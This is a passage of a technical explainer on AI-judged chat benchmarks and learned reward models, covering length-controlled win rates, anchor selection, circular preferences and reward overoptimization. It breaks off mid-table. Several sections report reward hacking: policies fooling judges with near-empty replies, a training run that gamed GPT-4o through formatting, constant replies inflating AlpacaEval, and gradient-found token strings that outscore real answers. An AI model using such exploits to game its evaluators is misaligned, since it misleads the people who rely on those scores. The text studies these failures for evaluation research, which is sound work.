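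Arena-Hard uses 500 harder prompts, which Li, Chiang and colleagues (2025) selected from crowdsourced data in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-quality Benchmarks*. They report a 98.6% correlation with human preference rankings at a cost of $20. Arena-Hard-v2.0 has 500 difficult requests from real users, such as software problems and logic puzzles, and 250 creative-writing requests. The version in NVIDIA's NeMo Skills toolkit uses OpenAI's o3-mini as the anchor.

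Both generations were still in use in 2026. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026), a June paper on using reward models to train policies, reports win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 and against GPT-4-0314, a March 2023 version of GPT-4, on the original Arena-Hard. The newer GPT-4.1 judged the Arena-Hard comparisons. Comparing against old models keeps results comparable with earlier papers, but those models are easy for the models of late 2026 to beat.

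*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) used Arena-Hard-v2.0 to score chat models that ten AI agents had each trained from the same base model. The scores ranged only from 0.6 to 12.0, so the fixed model was too strong for this comparison. If two models win 3% and 6% of 500 comparisons, their results can differ on at most 45 prompts, and any ranking of the two depends on those prompts.

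People also voted on the ten models' answers. Benchmarks scored by AI judges predicted the votes best, and one of them, WildBench, had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the human ratings. The model with the best score on a mathematics competition came eighth in the votes. Ten models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but the result supports using AI judges to evaluate chat, since the alternative is often a benchmark that tests something else.

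### Taking length out of the win rate

Both people and AI judges tend to prefer longer answers, so a developer can raise a win rate without improving the content. Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, and then as concisely as possible. The detailed answers won 64.3% of the time against the model's normal answers, and the concise ones won 22.9%.

The length-controlled win rate estimates what the result would have been with answers of equal length. Stiennon and colleagues had made a similar correction for summaries. For each instruction, the method predicts the judge's preference with the formula

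P(model's answer preferred) = sigmoid(θ + φ × tanh(d) + ψ × γ).

Here d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the anchor's, divided by the standard deviation of these differences. θ is the model's general strength compared with the anchor, and φ measures how much length affects the judge's preference for this model. γ describes how difficult the instruction is for the anchor, and ψ how much that difficulty affects the comparison. The calculation has four steps:

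1. Collect the judge's preferences for all the models on the leaderboard, of which there were more than 120.
2. Estimate γ for each of the 805 instructions from all the models together, with ψ fixed at 1.
3. Keep those values of γ, and estimate θ, φ and ψ for each model separately from its own 805 comparisons.
4. Set d to zero, compute the probability for each instruction, and average the results.

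Suppose θ and ψ are 0 and φ is 1. On an instruction where the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the anchor's, tanh(1) is 0.76 and the predicted preference is 68%. At two standard deviations it is only 72%, because tanh flattens out. Setting d to zero gives 50% in both cases.

Each model is estimated separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the older scores. As with an ordinary win rate, the formula gives a model 50% against itself, and swapping the model and the anchor turns a score of 30% into 70%.

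With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged from 41.9% with concise answers to 51.6% with detailed ones. Some models still scored higher with detailed answers, such as Claude 2.1, which rose from 25.3% to 30.3%. This gain may come from remaining bias or from extra information in the longer answers. The formula doesn't separate these explanations, because it corrects for any benefit that comes with length.

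The method also needs a model's answers to vary in length relative to the anchor's. If they are nearly always longer, the estimate for equal length is an extrapolation. A dishonest developer could also exploit the correction by cutting short the answers on which a model does badly, so that the regression attributes the losses to length. Dubois and colleagues added a small penalty on φ to make this harder.

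### Agreement with human rankings

Researchers usually check these benchmarks against Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. AlpacaEval's documentation lists the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena as 0.93 before length control and 0.98 after, while the paper by Dubois and colleagues lists 0.94 and 0.98. The paper's comparison covers 38 models and has a p-value of 0.07, so the improvement could be partly due to chance.

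*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* found a larger improvement with 20 models, from 0.81 to 0.95. That study used a version of the Chatbot Arena ranking that already controlled for style, so correcting for length could help more. LMSYS (2024), which runs the site, had introduced style control to adjust human votes for length, headers, bold text and lists. The adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet substantially.

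People's votes also show the bias toward longer answers that length control removes from the judge. In the votes that Huang and colleagues collected in 2026, the longer answer won 72% of the time when voters picked a winner. Papers should state whether their target is agreement with raw human votes or with votes adjusted for style.

A correlation of 0.98 is also easier to reach when the models differ greatly in quality. AlpacaEval's leaderboard ran from Alpaca 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, and almost any sensible test would put those two in the right order. Developers more often want to compare models of similar quality, where agreement is much lower.

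### The judge is a learned reward too

An AI judge is similar to a reward model. It learns its preferences in training and assigns a number to a prompt and a pair of responses, which developers use to choose between models. The log-odds of its preference correspond to the difference between the two responses' rewards. The judge can therefore overrate some texts, and optimising against it can find them.

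Open models trained with RLHF dropped the most places on AlpacaEval's leaderboard when it controlled for length, which fits the hypothesis that they had exploited the judge's bias towards longer answers. Their developers needn't have intended this, because a team that keeps whichever version scores best on a benchmark is already optimising against the judge.

Deliberate attacks can inflate win rates much further. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a constant reply unrelated to any question reached an 86.5% length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. The high correlations with human rankings don't rule out such failures, because they come from ordinary models answering normally. An accuracy benchmark for reward models has the same limitation.

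### Judges that can see the correct answer

For questions with a known answer, developers often show the judge that answer and ask only whether a response matches it. Judges can still make mistakes on this task, though it ought to be much harder to get wrong. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, began to doubt their judge when a training run collapsed. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, often just an opening phrase with no solution, and the judge was marking them correct.

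They then tested ten near-empty replies on several judges, each of which was given the correct answer. The table shows the share of replies marked correct on a dataset of questions from many subjects.

| Judge | Average of the ten replies | Most successful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
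| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

The average is already pessimistic for a benchmark of ordinary models, because few models answer with a single punctuation mark. The right-hand column matters more for training, since a policy needs to find only one reply that fools the judge. The strongest judges did well here, but o1 accepted one of the replies 10.8% of the time on a second dataset.

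Larger models did not necessarily do better, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model did far worse than the 7-billion-parameter one. Zhao and colleagues found that leaving the question out of the judge's instructions helped substantially. One possible explanation is that a capable model starts solving the question itself and then confuses its own answer with the one it is marking.

The failure was also easy to train away. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. A 7B judge trained on the combined data accepted almost none of the ten replies on any of five datasets, although none of those replies appeared in the added data. It also agreed closely with human markers on ordinary responses. That is encouraging for this weakness, but a policy can find others, including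 ones it can exploit with replies that look like real answers.

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) reports a run that trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on questions from the HotpotQA dataset. GPT-4o, which saw the correct answer to each question, provided the reward. At around training step 400, the share of the model's answers that GPT-4o marked correct on SimpleQA, a separate set of factual questions, began to climb from about 5% to about 95%. Nothing similar happened in the team's other 15 runs, which used different models or mixtures of rewards.

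The model hadn't learned the facts. On a fixed set of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, the judge marked 31.3% of the responses correct, but only 6.7% of all the responses contained the reference answer or its main words. The figure before training was 8.0%. Of the 47 responses marked correct, about 40 didn't contain the answer. (The post's summary applies the 6.7% to the responses marked correct, but its detailed results imply about 15% for those.)

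The presentation had changed. The responses were longer and had more headings and lists, along with invented background sections. Su's team told GPT-4o to reformat the original model's responses in a similar way while keeping the content the same, and the share marked correct rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. Some of this rise could have come from GPT-4o correcting answers as it reformatted them. Searching the reformatted responses for the reference answer would have tested that.

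The judge was consistently wrong when it marked the responses again. Over five repetitions, the average was 33.1% with a standard deviation of 0.9 points.

The team switched to a much shorter set of instructions for the judge and hasn't seen the problem since. This is limited evidence of a fix, because the first judge caused trouble in only one run of 16. If the new judge failed equally often, it would take about 47 comparable runs for the chance of seeing no failures to fall below 5%. The more useful lesson is that a plain text search for the correct answer revealed the failure. Such a search misses some correct answers and accepts some wrong ones, but good formatting doesn't make an answer more likely to pass.

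### Choosing the anchor

Even with a good judge, a benchmark can rank models badly because of its anchor, the fixed model that the others are compared with. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried each of 22 models as the anchor on Arena-Hard-v2.0. Five judges compared every pair of models on all 750 prompts, a total of 866,250 comparisons, which gave a full ranking for each judge. The researchers checked each anchor's ranking against these full rankings and the human ranking from Chatbot Arena.

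They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. These are some of the results with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge:

| Anchor | τ with the full ranking | τ with the human ranking | Informative comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 | 57.8% |
| o3-mini | 0.948 | 0.486 | 61.1% |
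| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 | 59.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.448 | 50.9% |
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 | 45.5% |
| Average of all 22 | 0.901 | 0.480 | |

Compared with the full ranking, the best anchor put about five of the 231 pairs of models in the wrong order, and the worst put about 21. The worst anchor was o3, the strongest model in the set, and the second worst was Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest. The gap between the best and worst anchors is 0.14 for the full ranking and 0.26 for the human ranking. The paper's text gives the gap for the human ranking as 0.19, which doesn't match these values.

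The evidence against using the strongest model as the anchor is solid. With all five judges, the ranking anchored on o3 agreed least with the full ranking. The evidence against weak anchors is less consistent, since Llama 4 Maverick was a good anchor with two of the judges (correlations above 0.9). On AlpacaEval, with 11 models, the weakest anchor, Falcon 40B, was clearly the worst (0.600). A preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, apparently AlpacaEval 2.0's own anchor, was second worst (0.782).

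A very strong anchor performs badly because it wins too often. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, no other model beat o3. If the judge recorded only wins and losses, those prompts would give no information about how the other models rank. A mid-ranked anchor beats some models and loses to others, which splits them into two groups. Even then, it can separate only about half of all pairs on a given prompt, because models in the same group get the same result.

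The judges in this experiment also distinguished slight wins from clear ones, which separates more pairs of models. The last column of the table counts a comparison as informative if two models got different verdicts against the anchor on the same prompt. With o3 as the anchor, many of the informative comparisons must come from these finer distinctions, such as a slight loss versus a clear one.

By these results, o3-mini, the anchor in NeMo Skills, was an excellent choice for those 22 models because it had the largest share of informative comparisons. But the right anchor depends on the models being ranked. For example, o3-mini was too strong for the models in Huang and colleagues' study, and it is presumably too weak to separate the leading models of late 2026. If a benchmark keeps the same anchor for years as models improve, the anchor will go from too strong to too weak.

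DeepSeek-V3's full ranking, based on every pair of models, had a correlation of only 0.495 with the human ranking, hardly better than the average of 0.480 for a single anchor. Most of the disagreement with people therefore comes from the judge, the prompts or the human votes, and more comparisons by the same judge won't remove it. Qwen3 32B's correlation of 0.581 is higher than the full ranking's, but this is probably luck, since it is the best of 22 attempts.

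Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the anchor matters about as much as the judge. Changing the anchor moved the correlation with the human ranking by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge, while changing the judge moved it by 0.18. The comparison somewhat favours their conclusion, because the gap between the best and worst of 22 anchors will tend to be larger than the gap for five judges, even if both choices matter equally. The anchor's effect is still large for a setting that most papers leave at its default.

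### How many prompts a ranking needs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether model A is better than model B, using only their results against the anchor. Prompts on which both get the same verdict don't help. Suppose A does better than B on 55% of the others, the decisive prompts. For an 80% chance of detecting this with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the number of decisive prompts has to be

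n = ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)²,

which rounds up to 617. With o3 as the anchor, only about 45% of prompts are decisive for a typical pair of models. The benchmark would therefore need 617 / 0.45, or about 1,372 prompts. With o3-mini it would need 1,012. Arena-Hard-v2.0 has 750.

| A's share of decisive prompts | Decisive prompts needed | Total with o3-mini as anchor | Total with o3 as anchor |
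|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |

So 750 prompts are plenty to detect a 60% share but not a 55% one. By the same formula, the smallest share they can reliably detect is about 56.8% with o3 as the anchor and 55.8% with o3-mini. Switching anchors helps about as much as adding a third more prompts, but it isn't enough to make a benchmark separate two close models if it couldn't before.

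These figures are also on the low side. A one-sided test assumes that the developer decided in advance which model ought to be better. Without that assumption, the 617 rises to about 783. A leaderboard of 22 models involves 231 such comparisons, so some will look significant by chance. The calculation also treats the prompts as independent, but groups of similar prompts would increase the uncertainty.

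In simulations by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a test that used the size of each win needed 930 prompts for the 55% case with an average anchor, compared with 1,143 for the simpler test. They also found that a trial with ten prompts and a few models is enough to identify the least informative anchors. For three models or fewer, they recommend comparing every pair directly, since that takes no more judgements than comparing each model with an outside anchor.

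### Preferences that go in circles

Ranking against an anchor assumes that if A beats the anchor and the anchor beats B, then A would beat B. An AI judge that compares two responses at a time can violate this assumption even on a single prompt, whereas a reward model can't, because it gives each response one number.

*TAME* (2026) gives a small example with scores on three criteria:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
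|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Criterion 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Criterion 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

A judge that prefers whichever answer is better on most criteria will choose B over A, C over B and A over C. A judge that averaged the scores would rate all three equally.

Circular win rates can come from averaging over prompts as well as from an inconsistent judge. The same numbers give an example if the rows are three prompts and the entries are a reward model's scores for three policies. The judge is then perfectly consistent, but B beats A on two of the three prompts, C beats B on two, and A beats C on two, while the mean reward gaps are all zero.

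*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* looked for circles on individual AlpacaEval instructions, where the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, about 4% of instructions produced circles when one model was clearly the best of three and another clearly the worst, and 8.5% did when all three were of similar quality. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% regardless of the models. That is barely more consistent than tossing a coin for each pair, which would give 25% because two of the eight possible sets of results are circles. On over 96% of instructions, at least one of GPT-3.5 Turbo's three preferences changed when the two answers swapped places.

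Newer judges aren't always more consistent. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers, reports circular preferences in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, argue that low overall rates of circular preferences (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) hide the problem. Their four judges compared summaries by eight systems on 30 documents. When they judged coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of all groups of three summaries formed a circle, but 33% to 50% of documents had at least one. Even a low rate can affect many documents, because eight summaries make 56 groups of three. At a rate of 0.8%, evenly scattered circles would affect about 36% of documents, and Llama 3.1 70B, the judge with that rate, had them on 33%. Mistral Small's circles were concentrated, and on one document 30% of the groups formed one.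 Methods that remove circles from a ranking didn't reliably bring it closer to human judgements.

Averaging over many prompts reduces circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In the AlpacaEval study, none appeared in the models' overall win rates, provided that the judge saw every pair in both orders. Smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were even against each other, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4 Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus about 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

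Differences of that size can reorder models with similar scores. When each of the 20 models served in turn as the anchor, only 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of models had the same rank in a given pair of rankings. Some of these changes are probably sampling noise, which 805 prompts can't eliminate.

Comparing every model with every other avoids dependence on one anchor. It raised the length-controlled benchmark's Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.82 to 0.86. But adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 would require 20 sets of comparisons. Matching each new model only against others of similar strength gave almost the same results with about five sets.

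### Ranking models and meeting a standard

The argument against strong anchors applies only to rankings. If a developer wants to know whether one system has reached a given level, the reference should be whatever defines that level, even if the reference wins most comparisons.

Suppose two models win 8% and 9% of 750 comparisons with o3. Each figure has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the results don't show which model is better, but they clearly show that this judge rates both well below o3. The 500 or so prompts on which no model beat o3 were of almost no use for ranking the other models, but they are strong evidence of how far those models fall short of o3.

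GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, uses a human expert's work on each task as the reference. According to *RRSI* (2026), three AI judges from different developers compare a system's work with the expert's in both orders, and the majority decides. A win rate above 50% means that the judges preferred the system's work to the expert's more often than not. Over 185 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about seven points, so a score of 54% wouldn't show whether the system had matched the experts.

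Bias in the judge also matters more when win rates are used as a standard than when they are used to rank models. GPT-4 Turbo may favour its own answers when it judges AlpacaEval 2.0. That would lower every other model's win rate, so a model that had matched GPT-4 Turbo could still appear to be behind it, though the models' order might hardly change. Using judges from several developers reduces this risk, although all three judges on GDPval could share a preference for AI-written work over an expert's.

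Many research papers need only this kind of standard. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend using a natural anchor where there is one. For example, if a paper compares a new training method with a similar existing one, they would make the newly trained model the anchor. They add that such results shouldn't be used to compare the other models with each other. The supervised model is an equally natural anchor for testing whether reinforcement learning helped.

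Huang and colleagues compared their AI-trained models with NVIDIA Instruct, the chat model NVIDIA had trained from the same base model. In the first round of human votes, NVIDIA's model had a rating of 1,182 and the best AI-trained model had 1,161, which corresponds to NVIDIA's model winning about 53% of votes between the two. After an adjustment for length and formatting, the ratings were 1,095 and 1,094. Whether the AI agent matched NVIDIA's engineers therefore depends on whether length and formatting should count.

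## Why a reference answer does not bound a learned reward

When a reference beats nearly everything set against it, as o3's answers did on about 500 of the 750 Arena-Hard prompts, it is tempting to think that no response could score much higher. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The reference is close to the best possible answer.
2. The reward model ranks answers as people would.
3. So no text can score much higher than the reference.

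The conclusion doesn't quite follow even if both premises are true. A ranking fixes the order of the scores but not the distances between them, so a reward model could rank every answer correctly and still put 50 points between a near-perfect answer and a perfect one. The argument also needs the score gaps to match people's preferences for every text anyone might give the model. If 60% of people would choose the best possible answer over the reference, for example, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a gap of only 0.4.

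### Better answers may exist

The Reddit posters' summaries got the top grade only 23% of the time, so those references weren't the best possible. Strong references usually leave room for improvement too. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts from a small language model and used a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true quality. They conclude that selecting responses with a learned reward is much like picking from normally distributed values with noisy information about which is highest. In a normal distribution, an answer better than 99% of the others is 2.3 standard deviations above average, but the best of 8,192 is about 3.8 above. Such a reference would still fall well short of the best response in that sample.

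The argument fails harmlessly when an answer is better than the reference, because that answer should score higher and the point of training is to find such answers. But some prompts, such as a request to roll a 20-sided die, leave no room for a better answer. For these prompts, the argument depends entirely on the reward model.

### How closely reward models match people

Reward models agree with people on average, over responses like the ones they trained on, but even there they often disagree. The small reward models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* ranked 60% to 75% of held-out pairs correctly, which is about the rate at which human annotators typically agree with one another.

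Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They took ratings of more than 7,000 things, people and concepts from EloEverything, a website where visitors vote on which of two items they rank higher. They then had ten leading reward models score each item as an answer to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept ever. The average Kendall correlation with the human ranking was 0.29, which means a reward model and the voters ordered about 65% of pairs the same way on average.

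The voters' top choice was "Universe", which came 320th on average in the reward models' rankings. If "Universe" had been the reference answer, a typical reward model would have scored hundreds of other answers above it. One model gave its highest score to "Sports bra" and another to the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The comparison is a little unfair to the reward models, because the voters saw pictures, answered a differently worded question and weren't a representative sample.

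### What the training loss leaves open

Disagreements of this kind needn't produce very large gaps, which come from how the loss treats pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly. If such a pair has a single label, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, from 0.0067 at a gap of 5 to 0.000045 at 10, so the gap grows until training ends. Disagreement among labellers can limit this growth. If one in a hundred picks the other response, the loss is lowest at a gap of log 99, or about 4.6.

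The usual output layer doesn't impose a maximum either, because it computes a weighted sum of activations. The standard loss has no term that fixes the score of a text outside the labelled pairs, so the network scores such a text by extending the patterns it learned.

Aouad and colleagues analyse an idealised case in which comparisons carry no information about responses outside the dataset, so the best estimate of an unseen response's quality is the average. A more cautious reward model that used this estimate would never score unfamiliar gibberish above a reference that the comparisons had shown to be good. No matter how a policy used these scores to choose its responses, their average quality would equal their average score.

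The same analysis limits how much real quality a policy can gain from M comparisons:

gain in quality ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The term with M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and a policy can't do better than pick the best of those. Even with p = 1, the 26 million pairs used to train the Skywork reward models would allow a gain of only about six standard deviations. This limit applies to quality, and a network's score for unfamiliar text can exceed it.

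A low average error doesn't prevent this. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) derive an upper bound on how far a selected policy falls short of the best one. One term of the bound is the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary responses multiplied by √(1 + χ²), where χ² measures how far selection has moved from those responses. Suppose a reward model is perfect except for one response, which the starting policy writes once in a million times and which scores 40 points too high. The root-mean-square error is 0.04, which would look excellent in any test on ordinary responses. For a policy that always writes that response, √(1 + χ²) is 1,000, and the product is 40 points.

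### The largest of many errors

Errors that are rare among all responses can become common among those selected for high scores. Suppose that a response's score is its quality plus an error, and that errors vary around an average of zero. The top-scoring response out of many will still tend to have a large positive error. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

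The size of the largest error depends on how often extreme errors occur:

| Responses drawn | Expected largest error, normal | Expected largest error, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 13.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 155 |

Both columns assume errors with the same mean and standard deviation. With normal errors, the largest error in n draws grows roughly as √(2 log n), so going from a thousand draws to a million adds only 1.6. In the power-law column, the chance of an error larger than x falls as 1/x³ for large x, so the largest error grows with the cube root of n.

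A response's score depends on its quality as well as the reward model's error, so the top-scoring response isn't necessarily the one with the largest error. If quality and error are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring response out of 1,000 will be about 4.6 points above the average score, with 2.3 points from quality and 2.3 from error. Selection then improves quality by half as much as the score suggests, and drawing more responses continues to help.

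Heavy-tailed errors, such as power-law errors, remove that benefit. Kwa and colleagues proved that when such errors are independent of quality and far more prone to extremes than quality is, the expected quality of responses scoring above a cut-off returns to the overall average as the cut-off rises. This is because an extremely high score is then much more likely to come from a huge error than from high quality.

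They also proved that a KL penalty isn't reliable in this case. Suppose an ordinary response has a 1/x³ chance of scoring above x. A policy that scores above 1,000 on one response in a hundred, and otherwise responds as usual, raises its average score by about 15 at a KL divergence of 0.15. If it instead scores above a million on one response in 100,000, the average rises by the same amount at a divergence of only 0.0003. With normally distributed scores, a divergence of 0.15 can't raise the average by more than 0.55 standard deviations.

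Real reward models look closer to the normal case, at least on ordinary text. Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, and the scores were approximately normal. The highest score their direct search found was 2.24, while the chat model's responses averaged 0.33. These results are reassuring about Starling, but 16,000 samples are too few to estimate how often scores as rare as one in a billion occur. They also note that they couldn't search all of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

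The table poorly predicts what training can find because it treats errors as independent draws. Similar texts share errors, so the errors in a thousand near-copies of one response vary much less than those in a thousand independent draws. But shared errors also help a search that learns, since one overrated text can lead it to others that are even more overrated. One of the trained attacks by Zhang and colleagues always outscored GPT-5 on the Llama reward model, while random tokens never did.

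### What happens to quality as the score rises

More optimisation would always help if a reward model's errors were normally distributed and independent of quality. The classic evidence that it does not always help comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). They used a gold reward model with six billion parameters, in place of human raters, to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs, then optimised against them with best-of-n and PPO.

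The gold score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted it well:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and β shrinks as the reward model gets larger. Under the first formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Under the second, it returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 samples, and it still held at 60,000.

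The smaller reward models' own scores kept rising while the gold score fell. At high divergences, the reward models' scores grew roughly in proportion to d, with no sign of levelling off. Gao and colleagues couldn't find a formula that fit these scores well, and the ones they tried underestimated the scores at larger divergences. Someone watching only the learned score would have seen no sign of the peak in quality or of a maximum score.

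Gao and colleagues think that the fall comes mostly from responses unlike the training data. If longer answers are always better in the training pairs, for example, a reward model may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping. Kwa and colleagues similarly suspect that the errors depend on quality, and they give an example in which selection fails although the errors are normal and average zero at every level of quality. The reward model judges very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes large errors on middling ones, within one standard deviation of the average. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling answers that got lucky. (Their paper puts the limiting quality at exactly average. It should be one standard deviation above, because the best middling answers need the least luck.)

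Quality can fall below its starting level only if the reward model overrates text that is worse than average, and an imperfect reward model needn't do that. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example, a score that is always wrong by the same constant and so still ranks every response correctly. According to Khalaf and colleagues, as selection gets stricter, quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their theorem allows at most one change of direction, which is too strong as stated, because quality that goes up and down repeatedly along the score ranking can produce several peaks.

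*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* later repeated the setup with open models and trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. Taking the lowest of the five scores, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, removed the fall in quality for best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples. For PPO, the ensemble also needed a KL penalty of 0.01, while a single reward model needed one 20 times as large, which reduced the gains. When the lowest score is used, a bad text scores highly only if all five models overrate it, which is less likely. But the lowest of five scores has no maximum either, and reward models trained on the same data may well share some errors.

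Aouad and colleagues studied how the peak in true quality depends on the amount of training data, which Gao and colleagues could not describe cleanly. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found that the highest true quality reached by best-of-n grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For their smallest reward models, log M fitted almost equally well. Returns diminish quickly under either fit, so adding data is a slow way to make high scores trustworthy. For example, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only a quarter.

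These experiments also treat the gold model's labels as the truth, so they leave out errors in the labels themselves. Writing about the paper online, Leo Gao distinguished three gaps: the reward model may fit its data imperfectly, it may fail on new text, and the data may not reflect what people want. People sometimes prefer answers that only look good, so even a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly could score a bad answer above a good reference.

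### A space small enough to search

For very short answers, the highest possible score is known. Christian and colleagues asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer. The vocabularies held about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2.

For a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, the highest score in the vocabulary was 4.56, for "LOVE" in capitals. Lower-case "love" scored 4.34. If "love" had been the reference answer, its score would have been close to an upper bound for the vocabulary, since the maximum was only 0.22 higher.

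Estimating the maximum from typical scores would have worked less well. The tokens' scores averaged about −5.3, with a standard deviation of 1.4. If they had been normally distributed, the highest of the 256,000 would have been around +1.1, about 3.5 points below the actual maximum. The real distribution has a long upper tail, which is expected when most tokens are nonsense and a few are good answers.

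Christian and colleagues then used the reward model's gradients to search for high-scoring answers of two or three tokens. They found "** LIFE.", which scored 9.45, and "** LOVE **", which scored 9.05. Some chat interfaces use these asterisks to mark bold type. The best three-token answer therefore scores at least 4.9 points higher than the best single token. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 4.5-point gap between "LOVE" and "** LOVE **" corresponds to odds of about 90 to one that a person would prefer the version with asterisks.

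Nobody knows whether 9.45 is the highest score a three-token answer can get. At 10,000 answers a second, scoring every one-token answer would take 26 seconds, every two-token answer 76 days, and every three-token answer about 53,000 years.

### Lower and upper bounds

A reference answer's score is a lower bound on the highest score the reward model can give for that prompt. The score of the best attack so far is also a lower bound, usually a higher one. For the dog story, the Llama reward model gives GPT-5's answer +30.63 and the gibberish +43.75, so its maximum is at least +43.75. Neither score sets an upper bound, so the maximum could be 44 or 400.

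The highest score a search finds can depend on where it starts. When Christian and colleagues searched for longer answers to "What is the best thing ever?", a search that started from a row of x's reached 9.68, while one that started from a sensible sentence reached only 9.34. If a search fails to find an answer that scores well above the reference, that is therefore weak evidence that no such answer exists.

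A reward model that accepts only texts of limited length has a maximum score because, as Kwa and colleagues note, it has finitely many possible inputs. An exhaustive search can give an upper bound on that maximum if the set of inputs is small enough, and so can an output with a fixed range. For example, a sigmoid on the final layer keeps every score below 1, although bad text may still score closer to 1 than the reference does.

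The other way to bound the score is to prove a limit from the network's weights. A crude proof is easy for Llama-type reward models, because they rescale the final activations to a fixed length before the output layer takes their weighted sum. If the rescaling factors are folded into the output weights, no score can exceed the length of the activations multiplied by the length of the weights. This limit takes seconds to compute but is probably far too high to be useful, because a score could reach it only if some text lined up all 4,096 final activations of an 8-billion-parameter model exactly with the weights. A tighter proof would have to follow the possible activations through every layer.

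Developers can more easily bound what a particular policy will do. If none of 10,000 independent responses scores above some level, then with 95% confidence fewer than 0.03% of that policy's responses to the same prompts do. This bound applies only until the next training step changes the policy. Limiting the KL divergence from the starting policy to K can also bound the scores of later policies. If the starting policy's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average score can't rise by more than σ√(2K), or about 4.5σ when K is 10. But this assumes the scores stay normal far beyond the range the developer has sampled.

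## Using the reference's score as a cap or a target in training

A reward model's score can go far above the reference's, but a developer doesn't have to reward the policy for all of the excess. A formula can convert each score into the reward that the policy receives in training. Four such formulas use the reward gap, written g here:

| Reward in training | g = −5 | g = 0 | g = 5 | g = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
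| The gap itself, g | −5 | 0 | 5 | 16 |
| Log-sigmoid of the gap, log sigmoid(g) | −5.007 | −0.693 | −0.007 | −0.0000001 |
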